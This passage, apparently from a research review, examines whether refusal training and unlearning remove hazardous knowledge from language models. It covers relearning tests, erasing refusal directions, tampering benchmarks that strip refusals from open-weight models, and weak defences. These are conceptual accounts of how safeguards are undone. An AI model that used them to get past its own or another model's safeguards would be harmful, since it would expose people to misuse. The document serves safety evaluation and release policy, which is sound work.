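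Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled the parts of Llama that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of a refusal-like opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random parts had little effect. They take this as evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing. The effect is small, and it didn't appear in Qwen, where the results for the refusal direction were also much weaker.

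A benchmark score from such a test therefore reveals little about whether a model would refuse the same questions in prose. If a model knows the answer to a share $\kappa$ of four-option questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

$$s = \kappa + \frac{1 - \kappa}{4}.$$

A score of 0.70 would then mean that the model knows 60% of the answers, regardless of how many of those questions it refuses in prose. Even this estimate can be too high, since always choosing the longest answer beats random guessing on the biology questions. A low score can show that training removed knowledge, but neither a low nor a high score is evidence of how well the model refuses.

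The same result shows that the model that refused in prose could pick the right answer, since only the prompt changed. Its similar accuracy on refused and answered questions is also evidence that refusal training had not selectively removed the knowledge it was meant to protect. But selective removal is still possible, because the refused questions might have been easier to begin with. Giving the base model the same questions would help show whether they were.

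### What needs a behavioural test

A probe alone can show that a representation distinguishes certain inputs, if it beats suitable controls on new data. That can be enough to refute a claim that training erased the distinction. To show that the model relies on the distinction, researchers need to alter it in the representation and observe the model's behaviour, with random changes of the same size for comparison. To show that the model has a capability, they need to get correct answers from it.

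For the forged tickets, a tester could start with multiple-choice questions, which don't require changing the weights. But picking the right serial code from four options is easier than producing it, and a working forgery needs more than the code. To test whether the model can write working instructions, the tester would have to get past its refusals and have someone who knows the railway check the full answer. The tester would also give the task to the base model, to see whether refusal training had reduced the ability, and to a model that had never seen anything about the tickets, to see how much of the task a model can do by guessing.

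## Does fast relearning show that knowledge was kept?

Correct answers are better evidence of a capability than a probe's score, but a model that refuses may not give any. A relearning test therefore trains the model briefly on the withheld material and counts the steps until it answers correctly. If the material is easy, a model that had never seen it might learn it almost as fast as one that already knew it. A low count therefore doesn't prove that the model had kept the knowledge, though researchers often interpret it that way.

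Suppose we use unlearning to try to make a model forget the serial code on the imaginary railway's tickets. After 20 steps of training on text that contains the code, the model gives the code again. A second model, identical except that its pretraining text never mentioned the railway, needs 25 steps. The first model needed only five fewer steps, so the test mostly measured how easy the code is to learn. If the second model had needed 2,000 steps, relearning in 20 would be strong evidence that the first had kept some knowledge.

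This control is expensive for language models because it requires pretraining a second model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models would qualify, and Jain and colleagues trained a similar control for their story models.

An easier control is to train on some facts and test on others. Suppose the railway has 100 stations, each with its own random four-digit code, and the unlearning covered them all. A tester trains the model on the codes of 80 stations and then asks for the other 20. The training text doesn't contain those 20 codes, and a guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If the model gets 15 of the 20 right, those 15 codes must already have been in its weights, whether the training took 20 steps or 2,000. The codes have to be independent, though. If they rose in alphabetical order of station, a model could estimate the missing codes from the ones it was trained on.

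### Evidence from the two controls

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) compared image classifiers that had undergone unlearning on a set of training images with a classifier trained from scratch without those images. Unlearning had reduced accuracy on the forgotten images to around 50%, but further training on only the remaining images brought it back to nearly 100%. The classifier trained from scratch stayed at 50% after the same further training, so that training couldn't have taught the answers by itself.

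For language models, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed the method of training on some facts and testing on others. They objected that counts of relearning steps have no reliable baseline. Their standard for removal is strict. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and a model has lost this fact only if nobody could tell from its weights whether the true answer was 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning process, this means

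$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger used accuracy on held-out facts as a substitute. Their facts included the years of 20th-century events and a version of the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP with less overlap between questions. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, applied unlearning to all five, retrained on four and tested on the fifth. Their measure was

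$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

Giving the original model the same retraining controls for gains from the retraining itself, such as practice with the question format. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

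The recovery rate doesn't start at zero, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 68%, a model that had forgotten everything would still have a recovery rate of 37%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 60%. The model would then still have most of the knowledge, since its margin over guessing would be about four-fifths of the original's.

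Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on invented names and birth years. With this set of facts, unlike the others, retraining after unlearning did not recover the held-out facts. Retraining had recovered them only before Deeb and Roger fixed an error in the set, which listed some names twice with different birthdays. The test can therefore come out negative, which makes the positive results more convincing. This result also suggests that experiments on facts added by fine-tuning overstate how well unlearning works on hazardous knowledge, most of which comes from pretraining.

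A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because someone could in principle train a model to give its hazardous knowledge only when a prompt contains a password. Retraining without the password might recover nothing, even though the model still had all the knowledge.

### Networks with readable rules

In a very small network, researchers can look for the knowledge directly. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to detect whether a list of true-or-false values satisfied any of several rules. One rule might be that values 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true. The first layer's weights show which values belong to each rule, so researchers can see whether a rule is still stored.

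They erased one rule with three methods. Gradient ascent raises the network's loss on the rule, the reverse of ordinary training. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to get better at the rule, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one using only the other rules. The table shows the median number of passes through the data, up to a limit of 60, before a network again detected at least 80% of the cases that satisfied the erased rule. The last column gives the cosine distance between the rule as stored in the rule-detecting neurons before and after erasure. A distance of zero means the stored rule still points in the same direction, and a distance of one means the two directions are unrelated.

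| Method | Retrained on the erased rule | Retrained on all rules | Retrained on other rules only | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (46% of networks) | 0.000 |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (83% of networks) | 0.004 |
| Distillation | 17 | Never | Never | 1.013 |

After gradient ascent or the task-vector method, the rule was still in the weights almost unchanged. Distillation left no such trace, yet the distilled networks learned the rule from direct training in 17 passes, only about twice as many as the others. Relearning speed on the erased rule was therefore a fairly weak sign of whether a network still stored it. Training on the other rules was a much better test, because it brought the erased rule back only in networks that still stored it.

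The distilled networks aren't quite a neutral control, because they failed to learn the rule even when the data included it alongside all the others. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the networks' new arrangement of weights doesn't easily accommodate another rule. A network can therefore resist relearning for reasons other than a lack of knowledge.

Training on the other rules revived an erased rule largely by reversing the erasure. On average, between 96% and 100% of the length of the weight change lay along the line between the erased weights and the original ones. For a rule with four values, a random change would average about 42%. The reversal probably happened because the rules share some of the machinery that the erasure had disturbed.

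### Hazardous knowledge in larger models

Nobody can read hazardous knowledge off the weights of a large model in this way, but researchers can measure how unlearning changed them. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods. For each weight $\theta_i$, they averaged the squared slope of the loss $L$ over $n$ texts about the target topic:

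$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

A large value means predictions about the topic are sensitive to that weight. The main measure is the relative change in these values after unlearning, $\|F - F'\| / \|F\|$.

They then retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B for a fixed amount and measured how much accuracy each gained on hazardous biology and computer security. The model treated with RMU, which scrambles representations of hazardous text, gained 0.27. The original model's accuracy must have been roughly 0.6, because the methods that reduced it to chance had cut it by 55% to 59%. RMU had cut it by 48%, or nearly 0.3, so retraining restored most of the loss.

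Across the 11 models, a larger structural change went with a larger recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This is weaker evidence that the measure detects hidden knowledge than it may seem, because part of the correlation arises simply because a model can't regain accuracy it never lost, and three of the 11 had barely changed. Another three gained at most 0.012 because unlearning had damaged them so badly that they also did poorly on general questions. Someone who looked only at relearning might have judged these damaged models the most secure. Ataee and Triantafillou warn that their measure can't show whether knowledge is gone, since a large change could equally come from suppression.

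Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why retraining works so quickly. They sorted the directions in a model's representations by how much the representations vary along them. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the most variation, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change there. It reversed much less of the change in minor directions. In a simplified linear model of training, the share of the change that $T$ steps reverse along direction $k$ is

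$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction and $c$ is a constant. If retraining has undone 95% of the change along one direction, it has undone only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that unlearning aimed only at a model's outputs leaves its internal representations "essentially intact". They base this on a test in which an attacker could also use the original model's representations. The attack raised the score of a model treated with gradient ascent from 25.2% to 58.6% on held-out computer security questions, slightly above the original model's 57.6%. Copying knowledge from the original evidently didn't supply the held-out answers alone, since the same attack raised another model, treated with a more durable method, only from 25.8% to 28.7%.

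### Methods designed to last

The more durable method targets the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure, retraining the model on four-fifths of the questions and scoring it on the rest. They combined the method with two earlier techniques, MLP breaking and CIR. MLP breaking pushes the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks away from their original values. CIR filters out the parts of each update that affect many kinds of text. The table gives accuracy on the held-out questions before and after retraining.

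| Unlearning method | Security, before | Security, after | Biology, before | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% | 29.0% | 69.0% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP breaking and CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| Both, in minor directions | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% on security and 64.0% on biology. It didn't receive the retraining, which may be why the gradient-ascent model scored five points higher on biology. Some of the gain in every row may therefore come from practice.

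CIR accounts for most of the improvement over the older methods. The further gain on biology, from 29.7% to 26.4%, is small for a test with only about 29 held-out questions. The gain on security is larger, but combining MLP breaking and CIR with an existing loss-smoothing technique did even better, at 28.5%. However, the new method reduced recovery in most comparisons on two other model families.

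Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* that ordinary unlearning recruits previously inactive weights to suppress the hazardous answer, forming an "inhibitory shell" around knowledge that stays in place. Their method limits how much training can change weights that weren't already promoting the answer, so it has to alter the ones that were. With this method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 31.9% after unlearning to 32.5% after retraining on a fifth of the unlearning data. With gradient ascent, it rose from 37.6% to 52.4%. CIR alone did almost as well as the new method, with a rise from 32.4% to 33.4%, so the restriction added little here.

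Low accuracy after retraining doesn't show that these methods removed the knowledge. Under Xiao and colleagues' formula, changes along minor directions still reverse, but slowly. They also argue that the training signal along those directions largely cancels out between examples, so even long retraining on related text might not reverse the changes. If they are right, the method gives useful tamper resistance, but the original answers could still be in the weights. Neither group compared its models with one that had never learned the material.

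### Unlearning and refusal

Unlearned models recover so easily that unlearning might just be a form of refusal. If so, erasing the refusal direction should bring the knowledge back. In 2026 a researcher tested this on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each treated with a different unlearning method. Only one version had a clean refusal direction. Of the other five, one still refused some requests after the erasure, one had stopped refusing before it, and three produced text too incoherent to judge.

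In the one clear case, erasing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 98% to 0% but didn't improve the model's answers on hazardous biology. The 95% interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Erasing a different direction, which separated the unlearned model's representations of hazardous text from the original's, raised accuracy from 34% to 58%, as did training on mathematics problems. In this model at least, the knowledge was still there, and something other than refusal was hiding it.

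The experiment also showed that benchmark scores can exaggerate recovery. After the second kind of erasure, the researcher read a sample of answers that had changed to the correct option, and only 40% to 47% included reasoning that supported the choice. The figure was only 60% to 63% even for answers that had been correct all along, so some of the confusion came from the unlearning itself. In another model, mathematics training raised accuracy on biology from 26% to 54%, but the general knowledge score also rose, from 25% to 55%, so the model had probably just become coherent again.

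### Image generators

Research on image generators has produced similar results. Developers try to erase concepts such as nudity or an artist's style from these models, and users often fine-tune the published weights to draw their own pets or products. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) found that erased objects and styles often returned with high visual quality after light fine-tuning. They infer that the erasure had only suppressed the concepts. But one of their two procedures used example images of the erased concept, and people use the same procedure to teach generators new subjects. A quick return under those conditions has the same weakness as the 20 steps in the railway example.

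Fine-tuning on something unrelated avoids this problem. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased the concept of guns from an image generator, then fine-tuned it on four pictures of a dog. With one common erasure method, attempts to produce a gun succeeded 2% of the time before the fine-tuning and 24% after. Pictures of a dog can't teach a model what a gun looks like, so it must have kept that information. But on another measure, which searches for prompts that get round the erasure, the same model's rate fell from 47% to 24%.

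Li and colleagues' own method leaves unchanged the attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of an input) that later fine-tuning tends to preserve. With this method, the rate rose only from 0% to 6%. It rose from 2% to 4% when the same number of random heads were protected, and from 0% to 4% when the least stable heads were protected. The choice of heads therefore made no clear difference by this measure, although Li and colleagues' choice did better against one kind of adversarial prompt. They acknowledge that no method of this type guarantees protection against someone who trains directly on the erased concept.

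These results transfer only partly to text. An image generator can use what it has learned about similar objects to draw a gun, and the picture only has to look like one. A serial code is useless if one digit is wrong, even if it looks plausible. Many erasure methods also target a limited set of prompts, so they may break the link between a word and an image while leaving the model able to draw the image. The closest equivalent in text to that drawing ability is probably the ability to produce insults.

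### Retraining a model that refuses

Refusal training isn't designed to remove knowledge. The unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested were designed to make a model worse at the target facts, yet most of those facts survived. It would be surprising if training that rewards a model only for declining had removed more. This argument rests on the training objectives, so it can't rule out accidental damage. But it is consistent with Łucki and colleagues' direct recovery of hazardous knowledge and with the fast relearning in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*.

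Retraining a refusing model first restores its willingness to answer. In Li and colleagues' inhibitory shell experiments, untreated Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 79.6% of adversarial harmful requests before retraining and 70.7% afterwards. These figures don't show whether its answers were correct. To test its knowledge, someone would have to retrain it to answer questions about some stations' tickets and check whether it gives the right codes for the others. Giving the base model the same retraining would show how much knowledge there was to recover.

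A tester can often get correct answers from a refusing model by changing the prompt, without retraining it, as in Epifantsev and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments. A relearning test supports only the weaker conclusion that the model's weights contained the information before retraining.

Retraining is more useful when the task is to write out a whole procedure, an ability that multiple-choice tests can't measure. But training on some items and testing on others works least well for procedures, because they share steps and learning one can help with the next. Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP partly because some of its questions tested skills, which are hard to divide into independent pieces. It is hard to tell whether retraining recovered a skill or taught it from scratch unless the model is compared with one that never learned it.

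## How well refusals last once weights are public

Researchers retrain a refusing model to find out what it knows, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it for any purpose. Someone who wants to misuse the model needs a version that complies and still gives good answers, and has no interest in whether refusal training removed knowledge in principle.

### What publication changes

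A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are and close the accounts of people who keep trying to get round its refusals. Casper and colleagues point out that it loses both options once it publishes the weights, along with the ability to monitor requests or recall the model.

Attackers also get as many attempts as they like. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

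$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each attempt to get past a refusal succeeds with probability $p = 0.02$, someone whose account the company closes after five attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, while someone who has the weights and makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't, but an attacker can also learn from the failures.

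Someone who removes a model's refusals can publish the altered model, so others can use it without repeating the work. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They also report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

On their account, enough training on enough data will undo any safeguard. Developers can only hope to make tampering harder, so a safeguard is best judged by how much effort it takes to undo.

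### Tampering with 21 models

Researchers used to test their proposed safeguards in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Seven kinds were malicious, and two used only harmless training data. They tried 40 variations of each kind on each model. They scored each altered model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

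A variation counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Write $\theta$ for the original model, $\theta_a$ for the model after variation $a$, $H$ for harmfulness and $U$ for the general score. The worst case is then

$$H_{\text{worst}} = \max_a \{H(\theta_a) : U(\theta_a) \geq 0.9\,U(\theta)\}.$$

The highest score after tampering was above 0.74 for every model, including five with added defences against tampering. For undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. These models' average scores across the malicious kinds of tampering were nearly as high, at 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to know which kind worked best.

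Preliminary tests on larger models gave similar results. After one kind of tampering, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 to Qwen3-8B's 0.81, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 to the 8-billion-parameter version's 0.83. After another kind, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89.

Some of the 21 models were base models with no refusal training, so their scores after the same tampering serve as a baseline. Qwen3-4B had a worst-case score of 0.85, against 0.89 for its base model, and an average of 0.76 over the malicious kinds of tampering, against 0.84. The Qwen3 models of other sizes followed the same pattern. Post-training therefore seems to have left only a little resistance.

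In Llama-3 the effect was the opposite. The chat models usually scored higher after tampering than their base models, though the difference was clearest at 1 billion parameters and slight at 3 and 8 billion. Hossain and colleagues examined each part of the score and found that the two versions refused about equally often, but the chat models wrote better answers. In Qwen3, the post-trained models refused more often and wrote worse answers to harmful requests.

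The score therefore mixes willingness with quality. Suppose two altered models each comply with 90% of harmful requests, and their answers rate 0.80 and 0.95 for quality. If the score is compliance multiplied by quality, the models get 0.72 and 0.86 although their refusals are equally weak. So Llama's higher scores don't show that post-training made its refusals easier to remove.

Making a model comply can also make it less capable. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 10% cap and kept whichever variation scored highest for harmfulness, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. The model complied, but it had lost most of its usefulness to an attacker. The cap excludes such cases, but the remaining answers could still be wrong.

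### Refusals lost by accident

Many people who fine-tune an open model don't intend to weaken its refusals. A law firm might train one on its own contracts, for example. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious kinds.

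The 0.35 figure probably overstates the damage that usually happens by accident. Even for the harmless kinds, the researchers kept the variation that weakened refusals most, whereas a business would keep the one that answered its customers best.

A simplified example shows how fine-tuning can weaken refusals without anyone noticing. Suppose a model opens its reply with a refusal for 95% of harmful requests (log-odds of about 3) and 0.25% of harmless ones (log-odds of about −6). A shop then fine-tunes the model on examples that contain no refusals, which lowers the log-odds of refusing by 4 for all requests. The model now refuses only 27% of harmful requests, and its refusal rate for harmless ones falls to almost zero. The shop tests the model on ordinary customer emails and finds no problems.

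Real fine-tuning doesn't shift every request equally, but the example fits Qi and colleagues' finding that refusals depend heavily on the opening words of the response. Someone who wants to keep the refusals can test the model on harmful requests after fine-tuning and, if necessary, train it to refuse again. But Hossain and colleagues note that a developer who has published the weights can't make anyone do this.

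Defences built into the model may help more against accidents than against attacks. One of the five defended models used a method called CRL. It scored 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended version. After malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85.

### Defences under outside tests

Casper and colleagues describe a large gap between developers' reports of how well their defences last and the results of outside tests. Developers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. In outside tests, the best methods last only several hundred training steps, and ordinary safety training often fails within dozens of steps.

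Part of this gap may come from the units. A training step usually processes several examples at once, so 300 steps with 32 examples each would be 9,600 examples, which is within the range the defenders report. But Hossain and colleagues, who include Casper, give both figures in steps when they repeat the comparison. If that is correct, the gap is real. Tests of several defences under the same conditions are more informative.

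There is also a good reason to expect defenders' own tests to be too favourable. Some defences simulate tampering during training, in effect by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \in A}\big[H(\theta_a)\big] + \lambda L(\theta),$$

where $A$ is the set of attacks that the defenders thought to include, $L$ is the model's loss on ordinary text and $\lambda$ sets how much that loss matters. The model learns to resist the attacks in $A$. An outsider can choose any other attack, much as Elazar and Goldberg trained a fresh classifier and recovered attributes that had defeated the one used in training. Casper and colleagues observe that existing defences of this kind each train against only a narrow range of attacks.

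Of the five defended models, the one defended with TAR, one of these methods, reduced the worst-case harmfulness score the most, from 0.88 to 0.76. But before tampering, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Harmfulness scores also depend on the quality of answers, so some of TAR's apparent protection may reflect a less able model.

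Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' general scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, yet average harmfulness after malicious tampering was at least 0.70. Four others left the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B within 0.04 of its undefended level. TAR, the seventh, lowered the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

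Some defences were built to resist weaker attacks, so the researchers also tuned two of them for a deliberately weakened attack and tested them against it. On Qwen3-8B, one of the two, Booster, reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A paper that reported only this test could truthfully call Booster a success, but against the full-strength attack, every combination of defence and model had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82.

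These experiments cover defences that aim to preserve refusals, not data filtering, which held out much longer in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

### Deciding whether to release

If refusals won't last, a developer should judge an open model by what it can do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the model for harmful purposes and tested what they could do. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

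A test of how well refusals last is only as reliable as its attempt to remove them. A tester who removed Qwen3-8B's refusals without limiting how much ability the model lost could end up with the version that scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, and conclude that the model knew too little to be dangerous. A competent attacker would keep looking for a better version. Testers therefore have to try at least as hard as attackers would, and check that the altered model can still do difficult work.

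They also have to consider what the model can look up on the web. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, so a model that knows a field may also search it better. But Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

A developer might also compare the altered model with models that anyone can already download. If the altered model can't do anything more than those models can, it should add little risk. But this baseline rises with every release. If ten models in a row each exceed the last by 5%, the tenth is 63% above the starting point, even though every step looks small.

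Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer gives access to a few people and then to more before publishing the weights. This can reveal misuse while the developer can still withdraw the model. However, if people can only send prompts, their use won't show what fine-tuning would do. The developer could let them fine-tune the model on its servers, and Casper and colleagues expect that the developer would not restrict the training data at this stage, so that it could see realistic misuse. Even then, a patient attacker has good reason to wait until the weights are published.

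Some arrangements fall between a hosted and an open model. A developer can publish most of a network and keep a few layers on its own servers, but the two parts must communicate for every token, which is slow. Attackers can also reconstruct small hidden portions fairly easily. Alternatively, the developer can publish encrypted weights for which only it can prepare inputs. According to Casper and colleagues, this encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest open models have.

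Safeguards outside a model can work well when the person running the model wants them to. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes open models that classify content according to a policy the user supplies. A business could use one to screen what its customers send to a chatbot, and only the business could switch it off. OpenAI doesn't intend these models to be used as chatbots, but it tested how they behave in that role because anyone who has an open model can use it that way.

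### Open models in late 2026

Refusals matter more as models become more capable. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for software development and other long tasks (Amazon, 2026). The table shows part of Amazon's comparison of Ergo with two other open models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4, and two closed models, GPT-5.5 from the previous generation and Opus 5.5 from the current one. Higher scores are better.

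| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 55.3 | 85.3 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 69.2 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 30.1 | 13.1 | 65.2 |

Ergo and Kimi did better than GPT-5.5 on all three tests. Abilities that only closed models had a generation ago are therefore now available to anyone who can run an open model. The tests cover software work, so they provide little evidence about biology or chemistry, but computer security is one of the areas where harmful and harmless skills overlap most.

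Gupta writes in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that the model's licence allows commercial use and fine-tuning.

Amazon promotes Ergo as a model that customers can adapt to their own data, and this kind of adaptation is how models accidentally lose refusals. A safety assessment of a model like this has to cover altered versions as well as the version its developer published.

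Amazon states in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it tests the upper limit of its Nova models' dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards before deploying any model that reaches a set threshold. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) report one such evaluation in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. The testing would work equally well for an open model, but users could remove any safeguards that depend on refusals or filters. If a model intended for open release reached the threshold, its developer would have to remove the dangerous capability or keep the weights private.

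Attackers already use open models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models, so attackers don't rely on open weights alone.

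The NCSC's remarks don't show that attackers had to remove any refusals. Much of the software began as a tool for testing an organisation's own defences, and a defender's request to look for a weak point may read the same as an attacker's. The agency also said that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. For this kind of misuse, securing the targets may achieve more than strengthening refusals.

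### Benefits of release and casual misuse

Publishing weights has large benefits, and many depend on the same freedom that lets people remove refusals. Casper and colleagues mention wider research and less concentration of power, and cite DeepSeek R1, whose release let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Arditi and colleagues, for example, could not have erased a refusal direction from a model they could reach only through a chat window.

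Open models also let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines. Gupta cites a survey in which 42% of businesses ran open-weight models in production, mostly for routine and sensitive work. Running a model in-house can be expensive. Ergo's smallest official file is 626 gigabytes, and the recommended starting server sells for $400,000 to $500,000. Many people will therefore use Ergo through a hosting company, which can monitor requests and run its own filters.

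People who use an open model through a hosting company get its refusals as the developer or the host left them. So do the customers of a business that builds a chatbot on an open model without changing its weights. Most of these people have neither the skill nor the motive to retrain a model, and a refusal may be enough to stop someone who asks for help with a crime on impulse. Refusals are a weaker obstacle for someone who can run a model at home, because they can download a version that somebody else has already altered.

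How much refusals help depends on the harm. Suppose 1,000 people ask an open model for help with something harmful, and refusals deter 950 of them. If they all wanted to write threatening letters, refusals have prevented most of the damage. If they wanted to make a biological weapon, the 50 who persist include the people most likely to go through with it, and one success could be a catastrophe.
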